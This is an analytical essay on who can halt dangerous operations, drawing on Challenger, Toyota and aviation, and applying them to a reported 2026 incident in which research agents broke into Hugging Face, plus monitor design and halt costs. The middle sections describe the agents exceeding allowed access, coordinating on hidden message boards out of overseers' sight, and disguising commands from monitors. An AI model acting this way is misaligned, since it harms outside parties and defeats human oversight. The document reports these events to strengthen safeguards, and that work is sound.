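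NASA's managers attacked the evidence behind Thiokol's recommendation not to launch. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster programme, asked when Thiokol wanted him to launch, "next April?" One of his colleagues said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against it, so Thiokol could in effect veto the launch.

The company asked for a few minutes to confer privately. Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, two of its engineers, argued again for a delay. Jerald Mason, the senior executive present, then told the head of engineering, Robert Lund, to "take off your engineering hat and put on your management hat". Four managers, including Lund, agreed to recommend the launch. *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, and all seven people on board died.

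Boisjoly and Thompson could only advise. The power to hold the launch belonged to managers who had to keep an important customer happy, and they gave it up in about half an hour. The officials who made the final decision to launch never learned of the objection. NASA had also, in effect, required the engineers to show that the launch would be unsafe, when normally the contractor had to show that it was ready to fly.

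Including the flights without O-ring damage might have helped the engineers make their case. They discussed mainly the flights with damage, and because one of those had taken place in warm weather, the link with temperature looked weak. The presidential commission on the accident counted both kinds. All four flights at 63°F or below had damaged O-rings, compared with three of the 20 at 66°F or above. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage was 35 in 10,626, or about 0.3%. An engineer who wants to halt a training run could face the same problem if she has kept records only of the runs that went wrong.

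In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that engineers and managers had come to accept O-ring damage as normal over several years because each shuttle had returned safely. She called this the "normalization of deviance", and disputed the idea that NASA's managers had knowingly risked the crew's lives. The CSB used the term for the running leaks at Richmond, and Blajev and Curtis used it for unstable landings.

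### NASA's technical authority

NASA lost a second shuttle, *Columbia*, in February 2003. Foam had struck its wing during launch, and managers turned down engineers' requests for images that might have shown the damage. The accident investigators recommended creating an independent technical authority to control technical requirements and any exceptions to them. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedules or programme costs.

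NASA set up such an authority and later reorganised it into separate lines for engineering, safety and health. A programme manager who wants an exception to a technical requirement needs someone outside the programme to agree. Disagreements go up both chains of command, as far as NASA's administrator if necessary.

The arrangement had a serious test in 2006, when NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both recorded a "no go" for *Discovery*'s July launch because foam might again break off the fuel tank. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them, reasoning that the crew could wait on the International Space Station for rescue if foam damaged the shuttle. The two officials did not appeal. *Discovery* returned safely, although that doesn't prove Griffin was right. Technical authority had not given the engineers a veto, but unlike in 1986, the person who made the decision knew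 about the objections and had to answer them.

### Toyota's cord

Toyota's assembly workers can raise a problem without having to decide alone whether to stop the line. Suppose a car spends 60 seconds at each workstation, and 20 seconds in, a worker notices that a bolt won't tighten. She pulls a cord, which turns on a light and sounds a signal, and a team leader walks over while the line keeps moving. If they fix the bolt within the remaining 40 seconds, the leader cancels the signal and the line never stops. Otherwise, the line stops automatically when the car reaches a fixed point at the end of the station.

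Most pulls of the cord take a few seconds of a team leader's time, so a worker needs much less confidence to pull it than she would need to stop the factory. The line stops by default if nobody solves the problem. On the conference call about *Challenger*, the default was to launch, and the engineers had to win the argument to prevent it.

In 2007 the BBC's Steve Schifferes reported that workers at Toyota's plant in Georgetown, Kentucky, pulled the cord about 2,000 times a week, while workers at Ford's new truck plant in Dearborn, Michigan, pulled theirs twice a week. Schifferes attributed the difference to generations of mistrust between Ford's managers and workers. The plants differed in size and age, so the comparison is rough, but those differences alone can't explain a thousandfold gap.

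National culture doesn't explain it either. General Motors closed its factory in Fremont, California, in 1982 after years of poor quality and bad labour relations. Two years later it reopened as a joint venture run largely on Toyota's methods. Most of the workforce had worked there under General Motors, which strongly discouraged them from stopping the line. With new training and cords for stopping the line, they soon built cars of about the same quality as those from Toyota's plants in Japan. The venture also promised to avoid layoffs and reorganised the work into teams, so the cords alone don't explain the improvement.

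"Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" describes a language model that trained overnight on a reversed reward, and suggests a cord like Toyota's. In a training run, the next checkpoint could serve as the fixed point at which the line stops. Any engineer could raise an alert, a specialist would respond, and the run would pause at the checkpoint unless the two had resolved the problem. Agents already affecting outside systems would need a faster stop.

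### Do the success stories prove anything?

Experience on the carriers and in other high-reliability organisations suggests that people will use a broad power to stop if their organisation supports them. Critics doubt that these cases prove much, because researchers picked them for their good safety records and had no comparison group.

The sociologist Charles Perrow made a more basic objection. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that serious accidents are unavoidable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, where failures interact in unexpected ways and spread before anyone can intervene. Complexity requires people on the spot to use their own judgement, while tight coupling requires strict central control because it leaves no time to improvise. Perrow thought no organisation could fully provide both.

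If he is right, the power to stop helps most where there is some slack. A carrier can send its planes to land elsewhere, and a training run can usually wait at a checkpoint. A fast cyberattack by AI agents would leave a person much less time to intervene.

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan tested the optimistic view on the US nuclear arsenal, which had never had an accidental nuclear detonation, and found a long list of close calls. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off the sabotage alarm. At a base in Wisconsin, faulty wiring caused the alarm to sound as the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. An officer stopped them by driving onto the runway and flashing his lights.

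The officer's quick action is a good example of someone stopping a dangerous operation, but Sagan argued that a clean record can owe a good deal to luck. He also found that organisations often learned the wrong lessons because people had reasons to hide mistakes from their superiors. The researchers who studied carriers replied that they aimed to describe how such organisations work, not to offer a recipe for safety. That is a fair defence of their research, but it gives a joint lab little reason to expect the same results if it copies the sailor's right to suspend flight operations.

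The accident cases have the opposite bias. Investigators study refineries that burned, and rarely those where somebody shut down a leaking unit in time. Looking only at disasters would make stop-work authority seem useless even if it worked most of the time. The go-around figures largely avoid both biases because they cover unstable approaches whether or not anything went wrong.

### What makes people stop more often

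Some airlines have changed their go-around rates. Blajev and Curtis heard privately of a couple of airlines with compliance close to 100%. Porter Airlines, a Canadian carrier, set out to improve its rate in 2015, as its director of flight operations describes in Gronlund's *Reporting and Analyzing Data Equals Positive Safety Outcomes*.

Porter promised not to blame pilots for going around, monitored its flight data and changed what the pilots said to each other. Under the old procedure, the pilot monitoring the approach either stayed silent at 500 feet or called "go around". Now that pilot must say "stable" or name the problem at 500 feet and again at 100. A junior pilot can therefore state a fact, such as the aircraft's speed, before having to challenge the captain's decision. Go-arounds rose from 0.75 to 1.73 per 1,000 flights. Porter made the changes together and had no comparison group,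 so it is impossible to say which helped most.

Air Canada changed the rule itself, keeping 500 feet as the height by which an approach should be stable but lowering the mandatory go-around point to 200 feet. Its *Stabilized Approach, Landing and Go-Around (SALGA)* reports a 74% fall in unstable approaches that continued to a landing. Some of that fall probably comes from the new definition, since an approach that becomes stable between 500 and 200 feet may no longer count as unstable. But pilots may also be more willing to obey a limit they find reasonable.

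The evidence for thanking people is weaker. *Stop-work authority*, an article in the trade magazine *Safety+Health*, advises employers to thank workers who stop a job, and the *Carl Vinson* commended the seaman who had lost a tool. No study described here isolates the effect of thanks. The main reason to thank people after a mistaken stop is the effect on their colleagues. An engineer who sees a colleague mocked for a false alarm will probably wait next time for stronger evidence, which may come too late.

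The UK Civil Aviation Authority's advice deals with the problem the *Challenger* engineers faced. A captain may still land from an unstable approach, but the regulator expects the captain to identify a specific hazard that makes going around the greater risk. Schedule pressure or unease about the manoeuvre isn't enough. A joint lab could likewise halt any training run that crossed a limit agreed beforehand, unless somebody gave a specific reason why halting was more dangerous than continuing.

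## Who can halt a training run at an AI company today?

The published safety frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind leave the decision to halt a training run to senior leaders. Since August 2026, OpenAI has also expected on-call staff to pause an activity if they cannot quickly explain a serious alert about it. The company announced this rule a month after its AI agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's staff had seen warning signs as early as May and let the work continue.

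### Missed chances, May to July 2026

The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit security flaws in software. Almost all the public evidence about the staff's decisions comes from a technical report that OpenAI published on August 26. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), released the same day by the non-profit evaluator METR, covered what the agents did but not how the company responded.

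Around May 26, while OpenAI was training several research models, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board where agents that were supposed to work separately were leaving notes for each other. The team also saw cases of forbidden internet access. OpenAI has not said whether anyone on the team had the power to stop a run, or whether the team asked somebody who did. Its report cites no rule that applied to what the team saw.

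Continuing a training run can do more lasting harm than continuing a test, because training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. The research model that later drove most of the attack was in training during this period. OpenAI reviewed one of that model's training runs and found that agents had increasingly probed systems outside their tasks, and that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication had risen sharply. A halt in May might have kept the model from learning some of these behaviours.

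On June 27, a security tool detected something scanning OpenAI's research network. Responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym evaluation and found that its agents were also communicating through a message board. The on-call staff nevertheless "advised that stopping the evaluation run was not required". The word "advised" suggests that the decision belonged to someone else, perhaps the team running the evaluation. OpenAI does not say whose decision it was or what standard the staff applied.

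Cost is an unlikely explanation, since staff can usually repeat an evaluation. The scanning may have looked normal in a test of hacking skills. The crew of the Deepwater Horizon also had a plausible explanation for an alarming reading, and no written rule required them to stop anyway.

The agents' activity crashed a shared software service late on July 4. The next day, responders found that someone had gained administrator-level control of it. They took the service offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and built a replacement. The evaluations resumed on July 7. OpenAI does not say who suspended them, and they may have stopped only because a service they needed was down.

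According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders of the July 5 response did not know about the message board, although one team had seen it in May and the on-call responders had seen it in June. The July responders fixed the security flaw they had found, and rebuilding the service happened to erase the board. But they did not address the models' tendency to look for ways around their restrictions. The IAEA's guidance for reactors would have required the staff to identify the cause before restarting. Agents were back on the internet by July 8, and they set up a new message board the same day.

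The agents broke into Hugging Face between July 11 and July 13. METR estimates that about 1,200 agents used the new board and about 700 of them joined the attack. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the attack had affected its own data.

On July 19, another security alert led the staff to investigate unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems, and they began stopping the active ExploitGym runs that day. At that point they had no evidence of a link to Hugging Face, which they found on July 20. They had halted the work on partial evidence and completed the investigation afterwards, as a reactor crew would. (Shutting down every copy of the models involved took until the end of the month.)

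OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered a response sooner. The warnings are much easier to recognise in hindsight, and the company has not published how many similar alerts were harmless. But the responders on June 27 had correctly identified what the agents were doing, and they lacked a rule for stopping the run on that basis.

### The 30-minute rule

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, describes such a rule. It works as follows:

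1. Detectors check the model's internal activity each time it produces a token, which is a word or part of a word. They pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators.
2. The investigators examine the agent's actions and whatever reasoning is available. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the system picks up concerning activity.
3. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams, at any hour.
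4. If the teams cannot conclusively determine within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

This rule requires a pause when there is doubt, unlike the decision on the eve of the *Challenger* disaster, when doubt led to a launch. The responders on June 27 could not have called their alert false, because they had confirmed that the activity was real. If the alert had counted as a boundary violation, the rule would have required a pause without a debate over how much harm the agents might do.

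The rule also gives halt authority to people below the company's leadership. The technical report says that responders who are paged can end the experiments concerned. However, OpenAI has not said who decides when the three teams disagree. In the same report, the company listed "decision rights" as something it still had to clarify, including who may pause an activity and who may approve resuming it.

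Only an automated alert starts the 30-minute clock, so the team that noticed the message board in May would not have started it by reporting what they saw. OpenAI plans a separate procedure for passing on what employees notice, with responses that depend on severity. That procedure should get reports to the right people, but it does not create the same presumption in favour of a pause.

The monitoring covers all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. Since August 7, it has also covered all other tool use by the more capable Astra models. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it checks.

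If both 30-minute periods run in full, agents can continue for about an hour after the system first detects a problem. On July 11, agents uploaded a file to Hugging Face at 4:35 am UTC and obtained confidential data from it three minutes later. By 5:04 they had posted working credentials on the message board. An hour's delay would have been too long to prevent that, but the agents then needed most of two days to do the rest of the damage. A pause at 5:35, an hour after the upload, would have come more than ten hours before they first ran their own commands on Hugging Face's servers.

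Meeting the deadline also depends on someone answering the page. OpenAI said in August that it was working on a system to end evaluations automatically if nobody responded within a short time. Silence would then count as a "no go", as it does in a launch poll.

OpenAI claims that its new monitoring would have caught the early activity and paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This claim calls for caution because OpenAI improved the monitors after studying this incident, so they should do better on it than on an unfamiliar one. METR also did not check the claim, because OpenAI's report was outside the scope of METR's investigation.

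The agents also tried to disguise their actions. METR found that agents had successfully replaced some commands with false ones in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale. OpenAI reported that none of the attempts it observed had altered the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately receive. If that is right, the monitors would still have had accurate evidence in this case.

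Even if the claim is correct, a page helps only if it leads to a pause. OpenAI's staff received an alert on June 27, two weeks before the breach. An extra day's warning would have helped little if the responders had again advised against stopping. The duty to pause is therefore probably more valuable than the earlier warning.

### Automatic halts

OpenAI has since made it faster to carry out a stop. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system, introduced in November 2026, for tracking and stopping research jobs. It covers work in which a model generates output, including reinforcement learning, evaluations and data processing.

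A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署"Control Room"控制系统* (2026), explains how Control Room stops a job. The monitoring system sends Control Room the job's identification number. The next time the job requests output from the model, the software finds that the job no longer has permission and refuses the request. Stopping a job takes up to 35 seconds because the software temporarily stores earlier permissions. OpenAI is trying to make it immediate.

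Control Room refuses all requests by default if it fails or if someone turns it off or tampers with it. A reactor's control rods work on the same principle. Control Room covers all of OpenAI's research jobs with frontier models, and the company is extending it to other research.

Depending on the risk, the monitoring system can alert staff or pause a job directly. OpenAI thus has both an automatic and a manual way to stop a run, as a reactor does. The 35 seconds start when the system triggers the stop or a person orders it, so they do not include the half hour that staff may first spend investigating.

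Control Room applies to reinforcement learning but not to pretraining. Reinforcement learning needs a steady supply of output from the model, so refusing requests for that output stops the run. Pretraining mostly processes existing data and makes no such requests, so someone would have to stop it another way.

On November 18, OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, a broader account of its safeguards that covers research, internal use and public release. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), training now takes place without an internet connection. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet anyway, the work stops automatically.

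This rule resembles a reactor setpoint because nobody has to judge how dangerous the situation is. Agents met the same condition on May 26, more than six weeks before they broke into Hugging Face. An automatic stop that day would have interrupted the training run while the model was still learning and forced somebody to decide whether the run could resume.

Similar rules are harder to write for dangers such as dishonesty and cheating, which come in degrees, whereas a network connection either reaches the internet or does not. In its August plan, OpenAI proposed thresholds for misbehaviour during reinforcement learning. The most severe cases would lead to immediate containment, and less severe ones would require a correction during the run or before the next one.

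### Pauses that leaders ordered

An on-call responder decides within minutes whether to stop a particular activity, while company leaders can take days to decide and can stop work that shows no sign of immediate danger. OpenAI made several such decisions in 2026, according to its August 18 statement, and Reuters reported another in September.

| What OpenAI stopped | Why | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
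| Frontier models in research clusters that could run code or use tools with internet access | The Hugging Face incident | Work resumed case by case under new controls |
| Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | To secure research systems and extend monitoring | Training resumed after two weeks |
| Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | To gather more evidence that the model would behave as intended | Still on hold on August 18 |
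| Work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules | Astra's possible hacking ability | Many jobs were still paused on August 18 |
| The planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend | OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November |

The Astra pause shows how a company can act before it is certain of a danger. OpenAI's safety framework calls a model's hacking ability "Critical" if, among other things, the model can plan and carry out new kinds of cyberattack on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal. In August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company slowed development and paused internal activities that did not meet its stricter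 security requirements.

These pauses were expensive. OpenAI acknowledges that its new security standards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". The pauses are some evidence that a leading developer will interrupt valuable work for safety reasons, at least after a public embarrassment.

But these pauses give little evidence of whether an engineer could have ordered one. The leaders who ordered them had the authority to do so without persuading a superior. They also controlled the restart. OpenAI decided when the two-week pause had achieved enough, and no outside body had to agree.

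The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra was different again, because OpenAI withheld a finished model from the public. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards. Cancelling a release protects users, but it comes too late for dangers that arise before release.

Anthropic has paused training environments, which are the sets of tasks and tools a model trains on. This is narrower than halting a run, since training may be able to continue in other environments. A joint lab might pause an environment when a fault affects only one kind of task.

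### Who decides under the companies' frameworks

**OpenAI.** OpenAI's main safety document is its *Preparedness Framework*, dated April 2025. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders, recommends what safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendations, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions. If a model reaches the framework's Critical capability level, OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards in place during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

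This process can stop a training run, as it did for some of the work on Astra. But it starts with an assessment of what a model can do and ends with a decision by senior leaders, with no role for an engineer who sees an agent doing something alarming at 3 am.

OpenAI's newer *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models that fall under the EU's AI Act. It overlaps with the older framework, which OpenAI still uses for its own approach to the most serious risks, including practices that go beyond what the law requires.

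OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the attorney general of Delaware confirmed that the committee could require safety measures up to and including halting a model's release. It can do so even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release.

That power expressly concerns releases. The board can also overrule the company's leaders on other decisions under the Preparedness Framework, and those decisions could presumably include continuing training. The committee is therefore a useful model for a joint lab's council, but a poor substitute for staff on a night shift. Its members can act only on what the company's staff tell them, and in early July even the leaders of the incident response did not know about the message board.

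OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument that the risks are acceptable, as used in aviation and nuclear power. A run would then need a positive reason to continue, much as a rocket launch needs a "go" from every team. OpenAI described this as an aspiration and was still working on the framework.

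The 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy left the main decisions on training and deployment to the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer. Staff could anonymously report breaches of the policy to that officer, but they had no power to stop a run themselves. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause regardless of what its competitors do, though its leaders can still order a pause.

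**Google DeepMind.** Under the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework, from 2024, the company would put development or deployment on hold, or take other precautions, if a model became dangerous before suitable protections were ready. The 2025 revision assigned corporate bodies such as the AGI Safety Council to review the company's response when a model reached a warning threshold. As at OpenAI, the process begins with tests of a model's abilities and ends with a decision by a senior group.

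### Was Perez right about running models?

Oren Perez's survey of AI governance found few binding requirements to stop, and he also concluded that no developer's framework provides for halting a model that is already running. His conclusion is largely right. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists conditions for halting development as a feature that developers' policies share, but these conditions typically apply when a model gains a dangerous ability before the developer has suitable protections. They don't cover a model with familiar abilities that starts to misbehave.

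Policies at Anthropic and OpenAI are partial exceptions. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic promised to prepare for emergencies, including by practising how to pause training and restrict access to a deployed model. OpenAI paused Astra jobs under its rule on Critical models, though because of what the model might be able to do rather than anything it had done.

Perez's conclusion describes what companies do in practice less accurately. OpenAI's 30-minute rule and Control Room both exist to stop models that are already running. The company says it already has separate ways to take a model offline in its public services. In August OpenAI said it would revise the Preparedness Framework to bring its new safeguards together.

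SB 53 holds large developers to their published frameworks, so a company that breaks a halt rule in its framework could be breaking the law. If the rule appears only in a blog post, the company may face nothing worse than criticism for ignoring it, and it can drop the rule without amending its framework. A joint lab's founders should therefore put the duty to pause in a document that binds the lab's leaders.

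### Can a government stop a run?

A government can ask a company to stop, and the company may comply. Anthropic withdrew two models in June 2026 after an order from the US government. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine a developer that refuses. That power covers models on the European market, so it may not apply to a training run in another country.

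If a company refused to halt a training run, or had lost control of its system, officials might try to cut off the electricity. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) concludes that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could do this both quickly and lawfully. They would first have to find the computers running the system. Data centres also have backup power, which kept them operating in two recent cases when they lost grid power. A court order would be the most realistic route, and cutting grid power would be a weak last resort.

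Colgan and colleagues also criticise current policy proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to carry out the decision. OpenAI had almost the opposite problem on June 27, when its responders had found the evaluation and knew what the agents were doing but saw no need to stop it.

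## When should an engineer halt a run, and what do mistaken halts cost?

An engineer should halt a run when the probability of danger is greater than the cost of the halt divided by the loss it would avoid. A halt of about an hour costs little compared with a serious accident, so an engineer can be right to stop a run over an alert that is probably false. A halt of several weeks costs hundreds of times as much and needs much better evidence. OpenAI's responders had no such rule on June 27.

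### Which signals can stop a run automatically?

Engineers can work backwards from fuel damage to a reactor's scram setpoint because they know how the measurement relates to the damage. Neutron flux indicates how much power the core is producing, power determines how hot the fuel gets, and experiments have shown at what temperature fuel fails. AI developers have no similar way to calculate how much deceptive reasoning in a model's logs is too much.

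Some signals don't need such a calculation. OpenAI's automatic stop for models that reach the internet, for example, needs only a single connection.

A program can stop a run when a number becomes invalid, but people often have to work out whether the hardware, the data or the code is to blame. In *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026), Salpekar, Varma and colleagues describe a recurring training job at Meta on about 32,000 GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing. Software handled most hardware failures automatically, but 37 interruptions involved invalid numbers or silent data corruption, in which a chip miscalculates without reporting an error. Engineers traced all 37 to seven machines, and their investigations took from several hours to several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters out of two trillion had suddenly jumped by more than ten million.

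A capability threshold could act as a setpoint if the developer chose the test and the score in advance. Hastings-Woodhouse compared companies' frameworks in 2025 and found that the thresholds were often vague. Anthropic had not yet specified which abilities would put a model at safety level 4, and xAI had named its tests but not the scores that would trigger a response.

Infrequent testing is another weakness, because a model could cross a threshold well before the next test. The frameworks called for new tests each time effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) grew by a factor of two at OpenAI, four at Anthropic and six at Google DeepMind. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends that staff report an ability long before it reaches the level that would require a pause.

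Monitors that read an agent's actions and reasoning usually grade their alerts by severity. A developer can have the highest grade trigger an automatic halt and send the rest to people for review. AiNews' *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks* reports that OpenAI's monitor for internal coding agents reviewed tens of millions of sessions in about five months. Roughly 1,000 sessions led to moderate-severity alerts, many because staff were deliberately testing the system, and none reached the highest grade. The alerts averaged about seven a day, few enough for people to review each one.

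The lack of top-grade alerts was evidence only about the work that the monitor covered. In August, OpenAI acknowledged that its earlier monitoring had concentrated on internal use and frontier reinforcement learning, and had missed some other work in which models used tools.

A developer cannot write a setpoint for behaviour that nobody has imagined. Before May 2026, a list of warning signs might well have left out agents exchanging notes on an improvised message board. A developer can set a time limit for explaining surprises like this, as OpenAI's 30-minute rule does for serious alerts.

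| Signal | Can it trigger an automatic halt? | What people have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Agents reach the internet or another forbidden system | Yes | Whether the run can safely resume |
| Invalid numbers in the computation | Yes | Whether hardware, data or code caused them |
| Monitor alert at the highest severity | Yes | Whether the alert was false |
| Monitor alert at a lower severity | Usually not | Whether the behaviour is dangerous |
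| Test score above a capability threshold | Yes, if the developer fixed the test and score beforehand | Whether the test measures the dangerous ability |
| Behaviour that nobody anticipated | No | Whether it is dangerous at all |

### How often is an alert real?

Suppose real danger occurs in 1 shift in 1,000. A monitor catches 90% of the dangerous shifts and raises a false alarm in 1% of the safe ones. More than nine in ten alerts from this seemingly good monitor would be false.

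Out of 100,000 shifts, 100 are dangerous, and the monitor catches 90 of them. It also raises an alert in 999 of the 99,900 safe shifts. Only 90 of the 1,089 alerts, or about 8%, are real, because safe shifts are so common that even a small error rate produces many false alarms.

With three shifts a day, the staff would get about 12 alerts a year, 11 of them false. After a few months, they might start to assume every alert is false, much as pilots came to ignore go-around rules they thought unrealistic.

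Cutting false alarms would help more than catching more dangerous shifts. If the monitor caught 99% of dangerous shifts instead of 90%, the share of alerts that are real would rise only to 9%. If it instead raised false alarms in 0.1% of safe shifts, that share would rise to 47%.

Having a second monitor check every alert can also reduce false alarms. Suppose it is as accurate as the first and its mistakes are independent. It would confirm 81 of the 90 real alerts and only about 10 of the 999 false ones, so 89% of confirmed alerts would be real. But the two monitors together would miss 19 of the 100 dangerous shifts, while the first alone would miss 10. Reactors avoid much of this trade-off through two-out-of-four voting. If the two AI monitors made some of the same mistakes, the second would help less than calculated here.

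A catch rate of 90% may also be optimistic. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that Nvidia's own diagnostic tool detected only 70% of the silent data corruption in ByteDance's production systems. Misbehaving agents may be harder to detect than faulty chips because they can try to hide what they do, as OpenAI's agents did when they tried to disguise some of their commands.

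AI models are also becoming harder to monitor. The UK AI Security Institute has tracked the properties that make it possible to catch an agent doing something undesirable. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than the institute expected.

A shift without alerts is less reassuring when the monitor is weaker. In the example, when the monitor raises no alert, the chance of danger is about 1 in 10,000. If its catch rate fell from 90% to 50%, that chance would rise to about 1 in 2,000. The number of alerts would fall by less than 4%, so the staff would see almost no difference. Engineers therefore need permission to halt a run on their own suspicion when no alert has sounded.

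### Why an 8% chance can be enough

Let *p* be the probability that the danger is real, *C* the cost of halting and *L* the loss that halting would avoid. If the engineer lets the run continue, the expected loss is *p* × *L*. If she halts it, she pays *C* whether or not the danger was real. Halting is the better choice on average when

*p* × *L* > *C*, or equivalently *p* > *C* / *L*.

If an alert is real 8.3% of the time, the engineer should halt the run when the loss she would avoid is more than about 12 times the cost of the halt. If a halt costs $1 million and could prevent $100 million in damage, it is worth making whenever the chance that the alert is real exceeds 1%. She should therefore halt on this alert, even though she will be wrong 11 times out of 12.

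ByteDance applies similar reasoning to hardware. When its software can't quickly identify a faulty machine, it removes a whole group of eight from the training job, although usually only one or two are faulty. Wan and colleagues accept the loss of the healthy machines because a longer search would hold up a job that may use about 10,000 GPUs.

*L* depends on what would happen without an immediate halt. An engineer who doesn't halt a run at once can still investigate and halt it half an hour later, so an immediate halt avoids only the harm that would occur in that half hour. If a model is slowly learning to cheat, the harm may be small, because the team can return to an earlier checkpoint. If agents are attacking another company, as they attacked Hugging Face, half an hour can matter a great deal. Engineers should therefore halt before investigating when the harm would be fast or irreversible.

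*L* is also smaller if the halt might fail. A halt with a 50% chance of stopping the agents avoids half as much loss on average as one that is certain to work, so the probability of danger must be twice as high to justify it.

*C* depends on how much the halt stops. When an engineer pauses one suspicious agent, *C* is close to zero, so a very weak suspicion can justify the pause. Halting a run that uses a whole data centre needs better evidence because *C* is higher.

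### What does a short halt cost?

After a scram, a reactor often takes days to return to full output. NukeWorker's *Operating Reactor Scrams*, a website that tracks US scrams, measures recovery as the number of days a reactor takes to return to 95% power. If a 1,000-megawatt reactor produces nothing for two days and its electricity would have sold for $40 per megawatt-hour, the owner loses 48,000 megawatt-hours, worth about $1.9 million. The plant also faces a follow-up inspection.

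Large training runs stop far more often than reactors. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta's training run on about 16,000 GPUs had 466 interruptions in 54 days, an average of one every 2.8 hours. Of these, 419 were unexpected, most of them caused by hardware problems. Training still ran more than 90% of the time, and staff had to intervene significantly only three times.

Developers have since become better at recovering from interruptions. ByteDance's system kept a job on 9,600 GPUs training for up to 97% of a three-month period. Across all its language-model training in three months, the company recorded about 55,000 incidents. Of these, 9,582 were restarts that staff ordered, mainly to improve the code or test new settings. These restarts show that engineers routinely interrupt training jobs on purpose, although in these cases they were not responding to danger.

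Larger clusters have more parts that can fail. Salpekar and colleagues estimate that a run on 100,000 GPUs would have a failure every 18 minutes. If every GPU had to stop each time, recovery could take up to 10 minutes, and the run would spend 44% of its time training. Meta therefore developed a method that restarts the affected group of GPUs while the others continue, which raises that share to 80%.

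An engineer's halt adds little to interruptions on this scale. If someone mistakenly halted a three-month run for an hour every week, the run would lose about 13 hours, compared with the roughly 65 hours that ByteDance's job lost to ordinary interruptions even at its best.

A one-hour halt also delays the run by somewhat more than an hour. Restarting a very large cluster can take another 10 minutes, and the run loses any work since the last checkpoint, so engineers lose less by halting as a precaution when checkpoints are frequent. Some developers have saved checkpoints only every 30 minutes, but ByteDance can save one after every training step with a slowdown of less than 1%.

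When a concern isn't urgent, the team may not need a separate halt. ByteDance often waits for the next hardware failure before installing new code, because the job has to restart then anyway. A team that wanted to inspect a model could also wait for such a restart.

A recent contract gives a rough price for an idle hour. Anthropic will pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month, or about $1.7 million an hour, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). The original deal covered all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre, with more than 220,000 GPUs, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026). The expanded deal also includes newer chips at Colossus 2, according to HotHardware's *Anthropic Inks Massive SpaceX Compute Deal Ahead of $2 Trillion IPO*, so $1.7 million is probably too high for Colossus 1 alone.

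Rental prices give a lower figure. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* lists a median price in November 2026 of $5.45 an hour for the newest group of GPUs and $1.60 for the previous group. At those prices, 220,000 GPUs would cost between about $350,000 and $1.2 million an hour. These are list prices, and a customer renting a whole data centre would probably pay less per chip.

An idle hour can also cost more than the rent on the chips if the company could have used them to serve customers. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in May that the company had planned for tenfold annual growth but was growing at a rate of 80 times a year, and didn't have enough computing power.

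Even at a cost of $1.7 million an hour, a one-hour halt is justified if 8% of alerts are real and stopping for a real one would avoid a loss of about $21 million or more. At the lowest rental price, that threshold falls to about $4 million. At the higher cost, a lab that halted for an hour at each of its 12 alerts a year would spend about $20 million and catch roughly one real danger.

### One hour or several weeks?

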